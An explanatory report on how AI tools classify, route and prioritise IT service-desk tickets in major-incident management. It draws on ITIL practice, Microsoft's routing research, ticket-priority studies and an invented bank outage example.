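# AI-assisted major-incident management in IT operations: effects on triage, priority and escalation

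## How a major incident is recognised, ranked and escalated

Major-incident management is the part of IT operations that deals with the most damaging failures, such as a company-wide loss of email, a payment system that stops, or a login service that rejects every user. Many of these failures first appear as ordinary tickets at the service desk, the team that takes reports from users. Staff there have to recognise when one ticket, or several together, needs a faster response than the rest. For decades people did this with forms, fixed rules and experience. IT departments now add AI tools that sort tickets, propose a rank, find similar past cases and write summaries, and some let a system act on a ticket before a person has read it.

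Most of the vocabulary comes from ITIL, the most widely used set of IT service practices. A British government agency began it in the 1980s, and the certification company PeopleCert now owns it. PeopleCert announced Version 5 in January 2026, which ITIL's own site calls "AI-native". However, according to ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Explained*, the practice guides carried over unchanged from ITIL 4, with revisions planned for the second half of 2026 to add AI use to selected practices. The ITIL 4 definitions therefore still apply to incident management.

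### From ticket to priority

*ITIL® glossary and abbreviations* (Hanna and Rance, 2011) defines an incident as an unplanned interruption to an IT service or a reduction in its quality. The definition includes component failures that have not yet affected users, such as the loss of one disk in a mirrored pair.

Triage is the first assessment of what a ticket is, how serious it is and who should deal with it. The Government of Ontario (2019) prescribes the order of work for its ministries. A service desk agent logs the incident, classifies it, sets its priority, attempts a first diagnosis using a script of standard questions, and reports it to the incident manager if it meets the criteria for a major incident.

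Priority depends on impact and urgency. Impact measures how much of the business the incident affects. Ontario places a failure in the top impact class if it affects more than 1,000 users, in the second if it affects more than 500, and in the third if it affects a single user or a small isolated group. Urgency measures how soon the harm becomes serious. A high-impact fault has low urgency if it will not affect the business until the end of the financial year, according to an ITIL example reprinted by Octopus ITSM, a software vendor. Under the UK Cabinet Office's *Technical incident management guidance*, staff judge urgency by whether a fixed deadline is close, whether users have an easy workaround and whether the fault is getting worse.

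A matrix then turns the two judgements into a rank. The Cabinet Office uses this one:

| | High impact | Medium impact | Low impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High urgency** | P1 | P2 | P3 |
| **Medium urgency** | P1 | P3 | P4 |
| **Low urgency** | P2 | P4 | P5 |

Other organisations fill the cells differently. *Major Incident Process*, which Jackson wrote for Wright State University in Ohio, reserves the top rank for incidents with both high impact and high urgency. Ontario does the same in a four-by-four matrix, where eleven of the sixteen cells are P3 and only one is P1. All three schemes, though, rank low impact with high urgency third. An incident in which one person cannot work and needs help now is therefore usually a P3, and a busy desk will have many of those.

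In a service-level agreement (SLA), an IT provider agrees with its customer to respond to and resolve incidents within set times, which depend on each incident's priority. Cabinet Office staff must respond to a P1 within 20 minutes and aim to resolve it within an hour; for a P3, they have two hours to respond and one to two business days to resolve it. Escalation rules usually depend on priority too, according to IT Process Maps' *Checklist Incident Priority*. In Ontario, even a P2 that reaches a specialist team outside business hours may wait until the next business day, so ranking an incident one step too low at seven in the evening can delay work on it overnight.

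### When an incident becomes major

ITIL defines a major incident as the highest category of impact, according to the University of North Carolina's *ServiceNow dictionary*. ServiceNow's *Major incident management*, documentation for a widely used service-desk product, adds that a major incident has its own procedure with shorter timescales, and that each organisation has to agree on what qualifies.

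Definitions of a major incident differ. Ontario treats every P1, and only a P1, as major. Jackson also includes the second rank. *How to plan for major incidents in ITSM*, from AXELOS, the company that formerly owned ITIL, separates major incidents from P1s. It classes an email outage as a P1 because it affects many users, but defines a major incident as one that stops the organisation from operating, as the loss of the patient management system would in a hospital. Any figure for how many major incidents a team or a tool catches therefore depends on the definition used. The definitions all describe an incident serious enough to need a separate, faster procedure and a named person in charge.

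Declaring a major incident means deciding to start the major-incident procedure. Ontario splits this decision between two people. The service desk agent reports that a ticket appears to meet the criteria, and the incident manager, who is responsible for the handling of all incidents, confirms or rejects it. The incident manager may also start only part of the procedure, such as the notices to users when a city-wide power cut leaves IT staff with nothing to repair. Ontario is cautious because a major-incident response takes specialists off other work, so it wants the decision based on objective, quantifiable criteria rather than a nervous reaction.

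Jackson lets many more people declare a major incident. Any member of IT staff at Wright State may choose the impact and urgency and may overrule the matrix, and a rank of 1 or 2 automatically makes the incident major. At night, the person choosing the rank may be a student employee on the help desk. The software waits five minutes, in case someone picked the rank by mistake, and then alerts managers and on-call staff. ServiceNow's product also lets a user propose an incident as a major-incident candidate.

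These arrangements matter more once software starts to propose the priority. Under Jackson's rules, a tool that set rank 1 would in effect declare a major incident, while setting rank 3 would keep the alerts from going out. In Ontario, the incident manager would still have to approve a mistaken P1. The check on a mistaken P3 would be weaker, because the incident manager rules on tickets that agents put forward, and agents may not put forward a P3. Staff must also check the queues periodically and reassess the impact of unresolved incidents, which may catch the error later.

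After declaring a major incident, the incident manager appoints a major-incident manager (called the incident commander in some firms), usually from the organisation whose service has failed, or from the central infrastructure group if the failure affects more than one organisation. Together they bring in the support teams they need. The major-incident manager opens a conference call, names a technical lead and settles on a plan. Outside suppliers go on standby. Users, customers and senior managers get a first notice within an hour, and users and customers then get progress reports every three hours. In a bank, the classification may also start a time limit for reporting to the regulator.

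Ontario starts counting the hour for that first notice when a major incident is declared, no matter how many tickets have already arrived.

### Two kinds of escalation

Staff use "escalate" for two acts. Hanna and Rance define functional escalation as transferring an incident to a technical team with more expertise. Hierarchical escalation informs or involves more senior managers. According to Emory University's *IT Service Management Glossary*, staff usually escalate hierarchically when an incident is serious, since managers must at least know about it, or when diagnosis and repair are taking too long and need more resources.

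Functional escalation often depends on a time limit. In Ontario, each support tier may have a fixed time to work on an incident before it must pass it to a more specialised group. An analyst who concludes that the fault is outside the team's field returns the ticket to the service desk, which reassigns it.

A ticket can therefore pass between several teams without getting closer to being declared a major incident. Suppose a service desk agent files a login fault under desktop software. The desktop team finds nothing and sends it back, and the desk passes it to the network team. Everyone has followed the rules of functional escalation, but nobody with the authority to declare a major incident has necessarily heard of the fault. Faster routing, one of the main things AI tools offer a service desk, speeds up these transfers. It helps recognition when the ticket goes to the team that can see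 the larger fault, but otherwise it may only bring the wrong team in sooner.

### Where AI tools enter

Automation in this process predates language models. Ontario allows a script to restart a website when monitoring detects that it is down, provided the system logs the action. The province also requires "human or cognitive analysis" before a monitoring event becomes an incident, and that wording is broad enough to include analysis by software. Newer tools do some of the work that used to require a person to read the ticket.

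| Step | What staff do | What an AI tool adds |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Choose the category, the affected service and the team | Proposes or fills in these fields from the text of the ticket |
| Priority | Judge impact and urgency and apply the matrix | Predicts the priority or severity from past tickets |
| First diagnosis | Search known errors and old incidents | Lists similar incidents and may suggest a cause |
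| Handover and updates | Write notes for the next team, managers and users | Drafts a summary of the ticket and the work so far |
| First handling | Pick up the ticket from the queue | As an AI agent, investigates and acts through other software before a person looks |

The tools differ in how easily a person can catch a mistake. An agent at the desk can compare a proposed category with the ticket in a few seconds. A summary is harder to check, because a reader who wants to know what it left out has to go back to the full record, which the summary was meant to avoid. ServiceNow's *Major Incident Management process* (2025) opens with a summary written by OpenAI-powered software, and the company says it does not guarantee such results to be "accurate or complete". That summary condenses a static page of documentation, whereas an incident record changes while people are working from it.

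Recall and precision measure how well a tool or a team recognises major incidents. Recall is the share of true major incidents that it flags as major, and precision is the share of the incidents it flags as major that truly are. A confidence score is the number a model attaches to its own output, and departments often use it to decide whether a person must check that output.

In a hypothetical year with 20 major incidents, a tool flags 30 incidents as major and is right about 15. Its recall is 15 out of 20, or 75 per cent, and its precision is 15 out of 30, or 50 per cent. The 15 false alarms take up staff time, which is Ontario's concern. The response to the five missed incidents is delayed until someone notices them by other means. A department can usually raise recall by flagging more incidents and accepting lower precision. How far it should go depends on what an hour of undetected outage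 costs compared with an unnecessary conference call.

Both measures also depend on what counts as one case. A test that scores tickets one by one will not show whether a tool can recognise an incident spread across many tickets.

### Fourteen tickets at a bank

An invented example illustrates the difficulty. Staff in every branch of a bank sign in to their applications through a shared login service. One morning the service starts to fail, and fourteen tickets arrive from five branches between 08:40 and 09:10. In nine of them the affected-service field is blank, which is unsurprising because a cashier can see that an application will not open but has no reason to know which service it depends on.

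The bank uses the matrix printed above and treats a P1 as a major incident. Its SLA sets these times:

| Priority | Response | Restoration |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 15 minutes | 4 hours |
| P3 | 4 hours | 2 working days |

Each ticket on its own is a P3 because a few people cannot work, which is low impact and high urgency. Together, the tickets show that a service every branch depends on is failing, which is a P1. The Cabinet Office lists an outage of single sign-on, the same kind of shared login, as an example of a P1.

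As a P1, the 08:40 ticket would require a response by 08:55 and restoration by 12:40, but as a P3 it requires no response until 12:40. The bank's staff could therefore meet every deadline on their screens and still not have opened this first ticket by the time the login service should have been restored.

This can happen without any agent ranking a ticket wrongly, because the error is in treating the fourteen tickets as separate incidents. An agent who ranks one ticket as P3 has applied the matrix correctly, and so has a model that predicts P3 for each of the fourteen with a high confidence score.

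Organisations do assign people to spot connections between incidents. Jackson explicitly makes the incident manager responsible for detecting related incidents that may point to a wider problem. Ontario sends every report through a single service desk, partly so that staff can cross-reference incidents and set priority with the whole organisation in mind. Ivanti, another vendor of service-desk software, says IT organisations regularly rely on first-level technicians to identify high-priority incidents correctly. At the bank, this work is harder than the rules suggest, because different agents may have taken the calls and a search on the affected-service field can find at most five of the fourteen tickets. It will find those five only if whoever filled them in named the login service rather than the application that would not open.

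A tool that compares the wording of new tickets might group the fourteen by 08:50, before any one agent has taken enough calls to suspect that they are connected. A different tool might enter a different plausible application in each of the nine blank fields and send the tickets to separate teams, each of which would then work on what looks like a small P3. The choice of tool could therefore affect who notices that the fourteen tickets are one incident, and when.

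## Ticket classification and routing

Classification assigns a ticket to a category, and routing sends it to a team. Software often does both in one step, because at many service desks the category determines the team. A wrong category can then keep a ticket from reaching the team that could see the larger fault.

### From text to team

A routing tool first converts the ticket's title, description and any completed fields into numbers. Older tools count words and give more weight to those that appear in fewer tickets, so "password" counts for more than "please". Newer tools compute embeddings, which are lists of several hundred numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings.

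A model then gives every possible team a score. The scores usually add up to 1, so people read them as probabilities. The tool picks the team with the highest score. If that score reaches a threshold set by the IT department, the tool sends the ticket straight to the team, and otherwise a person decides where it goes.

Suppose a cashier at the bank writes that an application will not open and keeps asking for a password. The model gives 0.52 to the branch applications team, 0.27 to desktop support, 0.15 to the team that runs the login service and 0.06 to the network team. With a threshold of 0.80, someone at the service desk reads the ticket. With a threshold of 0.50, the tool sends it to branch applications, the wrong team.

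Lowering the threshold saves more work but causes more routing errors. If a tool routes 700 of 1,000 tickets automatically and gets 95 per cent of them right, the desk has 700 fewer tickets to read, but 35 go to the wrong team without anyone at the desk checking them. The threshold also helps only if the scores are well calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten tickets scored at 0.9 belong to the chosen team.

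### Trained classifiers and language models

A trained classifier learns from old tickets which words and fields go with which category. It can return only the categories in its training data and must be retrained to add one. Staff can instead give a language model a list of categories and a few examples in its prompt, and add a category by editing the prompt. The model then writes its answer as free text, which another program has to match to a category.

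Towhid, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM for Enhanced Incident Management in Wireless Networks*, tried both approaches on 7,447 tickets that a large Canadian telecoms operator collected over four months. Their models predicted the network impact, service impact, root cause and resolution from each ticket's description. The researchers trained the models on 70 per cent of the tickets and tested them on the rest. The categories were very uneven in size, with few high-impact incidents and many routine ones.

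They judged the models mainly by F1, which combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The tool in the previous section's example, with 50 per cent precision and 75 per cent recall, has an F1 of 60 per cent. F1 is low if either measure is low, so a tool cannot score well by flagging everything or almost nothing.

The best version of BERT, a fairly small language model trained here as a classifier, reached an F1 of 79.20 per cent. A system built on Phi-3.5, a larger model from Microsoft, reached 94.98 per cent. For each new ticket, this system retrieved 20 similar old ones, ranked them by how informative their words were, and added the top few to the model's input. It took 11.34 seconds per ticket, compared with 0.87 for BERT, but the difference hardly matters when the shortest response time is 15 minutes.

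The gap is weaker evidence about language models in general than it seems. A support vector machine, a statistical method from the 1990s, scored 80.32 per cent with default settings, slightly better than BERT. The winning system also had fixed categories, because Towhid and colleagues had trained Phi-3.5 further on their tickets and put a conventional classifier on top. The versions that wrote free text could take new categories without retraining, but they did worse, and two of the three models sometimes returned nothing. The researchers had also removed duplicate tickets and tickets with missing values, both of which a service desk must handle during a large outage.

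### How an average hides rare categories

Towhid and colleagues averaged the F1 scores of the categories, weighting each by its number of tickets. This is common practice, but it can hide complete failure on the incidents that matter most here.

If 980 of 1,000 tickets are routine and 20 belong to major incidents, a model that labels every ticket routine has an F1 of 99 per cent on the routine tickets and zero on the major-incident tickets. Its weighted average F1 is 97 per cent, even though it identifies none of the major-incident tickets. The unweighted average is 49 per cent, which would make the failure easier to notice.

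Designers sometimes accept this weakness deliberately. In *DeepTriage*, Pham, Jain and colleagues (2020) describe a routing system for Microsoft's Azure cloud that merges all the teams with few incidents into one class called "Other". They reason that poor results on rare classes will barely affect the overall score, and that fewer classes make the model smaller and faster. This is sensible for a platform with thousands of teams. However, a team that looks after a very reliable shared service may receive few tickets in a normal year, and the model would then have no separate class for it when the service fails.

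### Microsoft's routing systems

Microsoft's DeepTriage went live in Azure in October 2017. It combines 16 models and suggests five teams for the engineer to choose from. The F1 score for the list of five was 82.9 per cent, and 76.4 per cent for incidents reported by customers, which are closest to service desk tickets. Its first choice alone was much less reliable. Pham and colleagues regarded this as the main obstacle to automatic routing, since no engineer would be there to choose another team from the list. Teams that applied their own fixed rules first, and used the model's first choice only when no rule applied, got above 90 per cent accuracy.

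*Continuous Incident Triage for Large-Scale Online Service Systems* (Chen and Lin, 2019) introduced DeepCT, which revises its choice of team as engineers discuss the incident. Across 14 services, it named the right team in 64.1 per cent of cases after one comment and in 72.9 per cent after five. A router that assigns a ticket as soon as it arrives cannot use those comments.

Microsoft's newer system, Triangle, tries to gather the missing information itself. It gives each team an AI agent, which works from the team's past incidents and its troubleshooting guides. According to Microsoft Azure, an incident that enters a team's queue first goes through a local stage:

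1. The team's AI agent decides whether to accept or reject the incident.
2. If it accepts, it records its reasons and hands the incident to an engineer for review.
3. If it rejects, it returns the incident to the previous team, forwards it to a team that the guide names, or leaves it in the queue for an engineer.

In *Triangle* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a global stage searches across the organisation for the right team. One AI agent rewrites the incident in the vocabulary of the teams' own documents and identifies the location of the failure, its symptoms and the skills needed to repair it. Another draws up a shortlist from similar past incidents and descriptions of what each team does. The shortlisted teams' agents then query their own monitoring data, share what they find and vote. A team with more than half the votes gets the incident. If no team wins a majority, the system drops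 the shortlisted teams, draws up a new shortlist using what the agents have learned, and tries again, for up to five rounds. After that, engineers may have to step in.

Yu and colleagues compared each of six services in the three months before and after it adopted Triangle. "Time to engage" is the time from when an incident is reported until the right team has it.

| Service | Correct team at first assignment | Cut in time to engage |
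|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 18% |
| B | 82% | 91% |
| C | 96% | 48% |
| D | 64% | 72% |
| E | 96% | 61% |
| F | 97% | 67% |

Time savings did not track accuracy across the services. Service D had the lowest accuracy but the second-largest time saving, perhaps because its manual routing had been slow to begin with. Most of its incidents came from monitoring templates that gave little context, which is also why Triangle often chose the wrong team.

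In a separate test on past incidents involving hundreds of teams, Triangle chose the correct team at the first attempt in only 54.7 per cent of cases, against 43.4 per cent for DeepCT. Within five attempts, Triangle reached 91.7 per cent, but this fell to 65.8 per cent when the researchers switched off its queries to monitoring data. Much of Triangle's advantage therefore comes from these queries, which a tool that reads only the ticket cannot make.

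Microsoft Azure reports that in January 2025 six teams were using the local stage, the AI agents were 90 per cent accurate, and one team had cut its time to mitigate incidents by 38 per cent. The accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how many incidents reach the right queue anyway, because if 85 per cent do, an agent that accepts every incident it is sent is 85 per cent accurate.

All these results come from people who built or run the system, and a before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of anything else that changed in those months. They are still better evidence than most vendors offer, because they cover live incidents and measure time as well as accuracy. *Intelligent Triage* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports a further accuracy gain of about 10 percentage points from a newer system that ran in Azure for more than six months. The system reuses individual reasoning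 steps from past cases, because often no past incident matches the new one from start to finish.

### Faults that fit no category

Faults without a precedent are a serious problem for a classifier with fixed categories. *TrioXpert* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2025) defines the task in the usual way, as picking the most probable failure type from a predefined set. A new kind of fault is not in that set, but the scores must still add up to 1, so the model spreads them over the known categories and may well give one a high score because the wording looks familiar. For example, an expired security certificate that stops people signing in can produce the same complaints as a forgotten password. With a high score, the misclassified ticket easily clears the confidence threshold.

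An "unknown" category helps if the model has learned when to use it. A language model's output can also state that no category fits, but it may instead contain a convincing explanation for a wrong answer. Sun and colleagues gave a single language model the monitoring data from 20 incidents and had two experienced engineers check its diagnoses. Half were wrong, and some of the reasoning contained invented steps. That task was harder than choosing a team, so the error rate does not carry over to routing, but the invented steps are a reason not to treat a fluent justification as evidence that an answer is correct.

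### What a wrong assignment costs

Researchers call the repeated passing of a ticket from team to team "tossing". *Triage in Software Engineering* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the term through two decades of work on software bugs and incidents.

The best measurements describe routing done largely by people. Chen, He and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Investigation of Incident Triage for Online Service Systems*, examined 20 Microsoft services, in which on-call engineers assigned any incident they could not quickly diagnose themselves. Depending on the service, teams reassigned between 4.11 and 91.58 per cent of incident reports. Five services were above 40 per cent, and the other fifteen were all below 19 per cent. Averaged over the services, reassignment increased the time taken to reach the right team by 10.16 times. The figures also vary with severity, which Microsoft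 ranks from 0 (worst) to 4:

| Severity | Reports reassigned | Average increase in triage time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39% | 15.17 times |
| 1 | 41.42% | 11.40 times |
| 2 | 27.82% | 7.15 times |
| 3 | 26.25% | 7.51 times |
| 4 | 14.81% | 27.09 times |

Incidents of the highest severity were rarely misrouted, but two in five of the next most serious were. Microsoft did not disclose the actual times, so a tenfold increase could mean minutes or hours. Some of the increase must also reflect the incidents themselves, since a fault that is hard to locate takes longer to route even if nobody makes an avoidable mistake.

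Chen and colleagues then tested six automatic methods on ten of the services. The best one named the right team first for 71 per cent of all reports, but for only 52 per cent of those that people had misrouted. Getting half of these difficult reports right would have saved many long delays. But in 15 of the 20 services, more than 80 per cent of reports had stayed with the first team assigned, so a department that handed all routing to such a model could easily have ended up with more misrouted incidents than before. A routing tool is best judged against the reassignment rate of the desk that will use it, which evidently varies widely between services.

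### The fourteen tickets after routing

Suppose the bank has installed a trained classifier and set its threshold at 0.50 to keep the morning queue short. Between 08:40 and 09:10 it routes all fourteen tickets without a person reading them:

| Team | Tickets | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| Branch applications | 6 | "The application won't open" |
| Desktop support | 5 | "My computer won't take my password" |
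| Network | 3 | "It times out when I try to connect" |
| Login service | 0 | |

No team has more than six of the tickets, and the team that could repair the fault has none. The first ticket, from 08:40, goes to desktop support as a P3. An analyst opens it at 10:50, within the four hours allowed, tests the cashier's computer, finds nothing wrong and returns the ticket to the desk at 11:30. The desk then sends it to the network team, which picks it up at 12:20 and finds the connection healthy. The ticket is about to move to its third team at 12:40, which would have been the deadline for restoring the login service if anyone had declared a P1.

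Unaided staff could have split the tickets in much the same way, but they would have been reading them in the same room during the same half hour. Chen and colleagues observe that one fault often produces many reports close together in time or place, and recommend that routing tools take account of this instead of processing each report alone. Zhao and colleagues describe a process in which software merges duplicate reports before assigning them. The bank's classifier doesn't merge duplicates or take account of how close together reports are in time or place.

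A better router would help the bank even if it never linked the tickets. If all fourteen reached the login team, an engineer there would see a queue full of sign-in failures from five branches and would probably raise the alarm. At 90 per cent accuracy, about thirteen might be expected to arrive if the router's errors were independent. That is unlikely, because the tickets describe the same fault in similar words and lack the same information. The router could send nearly all of them to the right team, or nearly all to the wrong ones.

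## Priority and severity prediction

Once a ticket has been routed to a team, its priority determines how long it waits there. Software can set the priority either with a rule that computes it from impact and urgency, using a matrix like the Cabinet Office's, or with a model that predicts it from past tickets.

### Rules and models

A rule can only be applied if the software has the facts it depends on. Ontario's impact classes, for example, require a user count, which may come from a form, from monitoring, or from the configuration database, which records systems, services and their dependencies. If the count is right, the rule returns the right class even for a kind of fault that nobody has seen before, but a wrong count gives the wrong class. A cashier who reports that one computer will not sign in has in effect entered an impact of one user, even if the fault affects more. An agent who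 disagrees with the class can see which input to correct.

A model can rank a ticket from its wording, department and other details even when nobody has recorded its impact or urgency. Zhao and colleagues describe studies that add sentiment analysis to detect urgency that the text only implies, although this would presumably rank an angry report of a trivial fault above a calm report of a serious one.

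A tool can also combine the two designs. In *Learning to Prioritize IT Tickets*, Lê and Ait Bachir (2025), who work for the service-desk software vendor EasyVista, trained a model to predict impact and urgency separately. A matrix then turns the two predictions into a priority. This lets the agent check something specific, such as whether the fault really affects only one user.

General-purpose language models can predict priority without training on past tickets. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) includes several prompts for assigning priority from a ticket's subject and body alone. One lists urgency, business impact, affected users and risk as factors to consider. The model can only estimate these from what the user wrote, and a cashier reporting a problem in one branch may not know whether other branches are affected.

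### What the recorded priority means

A model trained on past tickets learns to predict the priority or severity that staff recorded, which may differ from how serious the incidents were. These records also mean different things in different organisations. Even within Microsoft, teams may define an outage differently, according to *Assess and Summarize* (2023). *What do Support Analysts Know about Their Customers?* (2019) explains that IBM customers set the severity of their own support tickets and can change it at any time. A model trained on those labels would therefore partly learn to predict how worried customers were.

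Facebook's engineers record the highest severity an incident reached and never lower it, according to *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019). That label reflects what they learned after the incident began, which can be useful for training a model. A service desk that keeps both the first and final priority of each ticket can train on either. A model trained on the first priority will learn to reproduce the desk's initial guesses, including those that delayed the response to a major incident. Training on the final priority could produce more accurate predictions than those guesses, as long as the model's input contains only what was on the ticket when it arrived.

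Operators and users may also see the same kinds of failure differently. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) found that operators of online services reported most failures as low severity, whereas most failures rated from user reports and user numbers were of medium severity. The two scales use different measurements, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, a model trained on the operators' records would reproduce their lower ratings.

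### Twenty major tickets in ten thousand

Major incidents are rare, so most headline accuracy figures don't show how well a model detects them. If a service desk receives 10,000 tickets a month and 20 concern major incidents, a model that never flags a ticket is right about the other 9,980, which makes it 99.8 per cent accurate.

A more useful model might have a recall of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, meaning that it wrongly flags one ordinary ticket in a hundred:

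| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Ordinary | about 100 | about 9,880 | 9,980 |

The model's precision is 16 out of 116, or about 14 per cent, so about six out of seven flags are false. Its accuracy is 99.0 per cent, lower than that of a model that flags nothing. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 17 per cent, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.16 per cent would raise it to 50 per cent, because nearly all the errors come from the huge number of ordinary tickets.

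Lê and Ait Bachir had the same problem with about 26,000 real IT tickets from one year, 94.7 per cent of which had the same impact value. Several of their simpler methods reached 94.41 per cent accuracy on impact, but their F1 averaged only 24.28 per cent across the four possible values. A program that gave every ticket the most common value would get the same two figures.

Their best model, a multilingual language model that they trained further on the tickets, did much better, with an F1 of 86.80 per cent for impact and 70.22 per cent for urgency. But its results for individual values were uneven. It recognised 97 of the 105 test tickets with one rare impact value but only 26 of the 44 with another. For one of the five urgency values, it recognised 27 of 278 tickets.

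Even these results may overstate the model's performance. One of its inputs was the time between a ticket's submission and its latest permitted resolution. If the priority had set that deadline, as is usual under an SLA, this input strongly indicated the correct priority, and a live tool would not have it for a ticket that nobody has ranked yet. Lê and Ait Bachir also removed tickets with missing values, as Towhid and colleagues did.

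A much larger study, of about 2.5 million IBM support tickets, shows the effect of rarity. It tried to predict which tickets customers would escalate to IBM's management, roughly one in 250. Customer escalations are not major incidents, but they are similarly rare. The model identified 8,153 of the 10,199 escalated tickets, a recall of almost 80 per cent, but it also wrongly flagged 485,234 others, so only one flag in 60 was correct.

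IBM's analysts still found the model useful. They had told the researchers that they would rather look at too many tickets than miss an escalation, and the model reduced the number they had to review by 81 per cent. In a four-week trial at one site, five managers and analysts used the scores to sort open tickets for their daily meeting. The researchers observed that the meetings became more efficient, although they had no comparison group. Low precision is much less of a problem in a sorted list than in an alarm, because people can start at the top and stop when they run out of time.

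### Choosing a threshold

A department can calculate how many false alarms to accept. Let p be the probability that a ticket concerns a major incident, C_false the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. Flagging the ticket has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, since the flag wastes effort only if the incident is not major. Leaving it unflagged has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

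p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

and solving for p gives

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

If a false alarm takes up 5 staff-hours and a missed major incident takes up 200, the tool should flag a ticket when the probability that it is major is above 5 ÷ 205, or about 2.4 per cent. Many classifiers use a threshold of 50 per cent by default, which is right only if a false alarm takes up as much time as a miss.

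Suppose that at 50 per cent the tool would catch 6 of the month's 20 major tickets and raise 3 false alarms:

| Policy | Caught | False alarms | Precision | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | – | 4,000 hours |
| 50% threshold | 6 | 3 | 67% | 2,815 hours |
| 2.4% threshold | 16 | 100 | 14% | 1,300 hours |

The lower threshold has much worse precision, but its total of 1,300 hours is less than half that of the higher threshold. False alarms take up 500 of those hours, about what three people work in a month. The formula also doesn't account for the possibility that staff will take the flags less seriously after the first hundred false ones.

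The threshold also depends on what a flag triggers. Five hours is a plausible value for C_false if the flag calls several specialists away from their work. If it only asks a duty manager to spend six minutes reading the ticket, C_false is 0.1 hours and the threshold drops to 0.05 per cent. The average ticket at this desk has a 0.2 per cent chance of being major, so it is worth a six-minute read, provided that the reader would recognise a major incident. This is a fair argument for keeping human triage, and it suggests using two thresholds, a low one for asking someone to look and a higher one for starting the major-incident procedure. The same reasoning applies to when an AI agent should hand a ticket to a person.

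C_miss is the harder of the two to estimate. It should include only the harm done before someone notices the incident by other means. If many phone calls would reveal the incident within minutes, C_miss might be 20 hours instead of 200, and the threshold would rise to 20 per cent.

### Why the scores must be calibrated

The formula works only if the model's scores are calibrated. If the model gives half the true probability, a ticket with a 4 per cent chance of being major scores 2 per cent and goes unflagged. A department with 20 major tickets a month may need many months of data to check the calibration. The check matters most for low scores, where almost every ticket is ordinary.

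A common training method leaves a model's scores poorly calibrated. Because escalations were so rare, the IBM researchers trained the model on each escalated ticket about 250 times, so that escalated and ordinary tickets carried equal weight. This helps a model learn what the rare tickets look like, but its scores then assume that half of all tickets are escalated, so they overstate the real chance of escalation.

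The study treats a confidence of 0.88 as an 88 per cent risk of escalation, which is odds of about 7.3 to 1 (0.88 ÷ 0.12). Dividing the odds by 250 to restore the real proportions gives 0.029 to 1, a risk of about 3 per cent. This assumes that the score was accurate at the artificial proportions. The same correction turns the study's 50 per cent cut-off into a real risk of about 0.4 per cent, which largely explains the false alarms.

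The service desk in the example has 499 ordinary tickets for every major one. If its model was trained on balanced data, the correct threshold of 2.4 per cent would correspond to a displayed score of about 93 per cent. If a manager calculated the threshold correctly and entered 2.4 per cent in the settings, the tool would flag nearly every ticket.

Some confidence scores are not probabilities. Lê and Ait Bachir calculate theirs by subtracting the model's second-highest raw score from its highest, then dividing the result by the sum of the two scores' absolute values. With only two possible labels, raw scores of 4 and 1 give a confidence of 60 per cent, while 2 and −1 give 100 per cent. The standard conversion into probabilities gives 95 per cent in both cases, because it depends only on the difference between the scores. Their measure takes little computation and may help an agent see which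 predictions were close, but it can't be used in the threshold formula.

The shortest prompt in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* allows a language model to answer only "critical", "high", "medium", "low" or "very_low". Staff can't lower a threshold when the answer is a single word. They could ask the model for a percentage instead, but they would have to compare its percentages with what actually happened before relying on them.

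### Language models and security alerts

Some of the most detailed recent evidence on ranking comes from security operations, where analysts sort the alerts that monitoring software raises about possible attacks. Rieger, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification*, asked eight language models to decide whether each alert was a real threat or a false alarm, and to rank it as low, medium, high or critical.

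The researchers built a network of six virtual machines, ran simulated attacks on it and selected 178 alerts, of which 104 came from attacks and 74 from harmless activity. Of the 178, 136 were low priority, 12 medium, 25 high and 5 critical. Each model received one alert at a time with a short instruction and no examples. The last two columns of the table combine the high and critical ranks, which usually need immediate attention.

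| Model | Threats detected | Harmless alerts called threats | High or critical alerts recognised | Precision for high or critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 96% | 91% | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95% | 73% | 83% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 70% | 70% | 27% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 93% | 34% | 77% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 92% | 54% | 77% | 19% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 83% | 55% | 53% | 26% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70% | 30% | 47% | 24% |
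| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 56% | 11% | 37% | 16% |

Most of the language models detected threats well, though several did so by labelling most harmless alerts as threats too. GPT-4.5 Preview had the best balance, with an F1 of 85.84 per cent. A linear support vector machine, the kind of older method that also did well against BERT on the Canadian telecoms tickets, had a higher F1 of 89.64 per cent. It detected 89 per cent of threats and misclassified only 14 per cent of harmless alerts. The comparison somewhat favours the older method because it was trained on labelled alerts from the same network and the language models were not.

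The models did much worse at ranking. They chose the correct priority out of four for between 19 and 50 per cent of alerts, whereas calling every alert "low" would have been correct for 76 per cent. Seven of the eight models identified only one of the five critical alerts, and DeepSeek-Chat identified two. Olmo 3 put every high or critical alert in one of those two ranks, but it put 153 of the 178 alerts there, which leaves an analyst with almost as much to read as before. Rieger and colleagues tested the simpler classifiers only on detection, so the study does not show whether those classifiers would have ranked the alerts better.

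The correct answers in the ranking test came from the severity levels in the monitoring software's rules, not from human judgement, and the researchers withheld these levels from the models. Some of the apparent errors may therefore be reasonable rankings that differ from the rules. The test had only five critical alerts, so each one shifts recall by 20 percentage points. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

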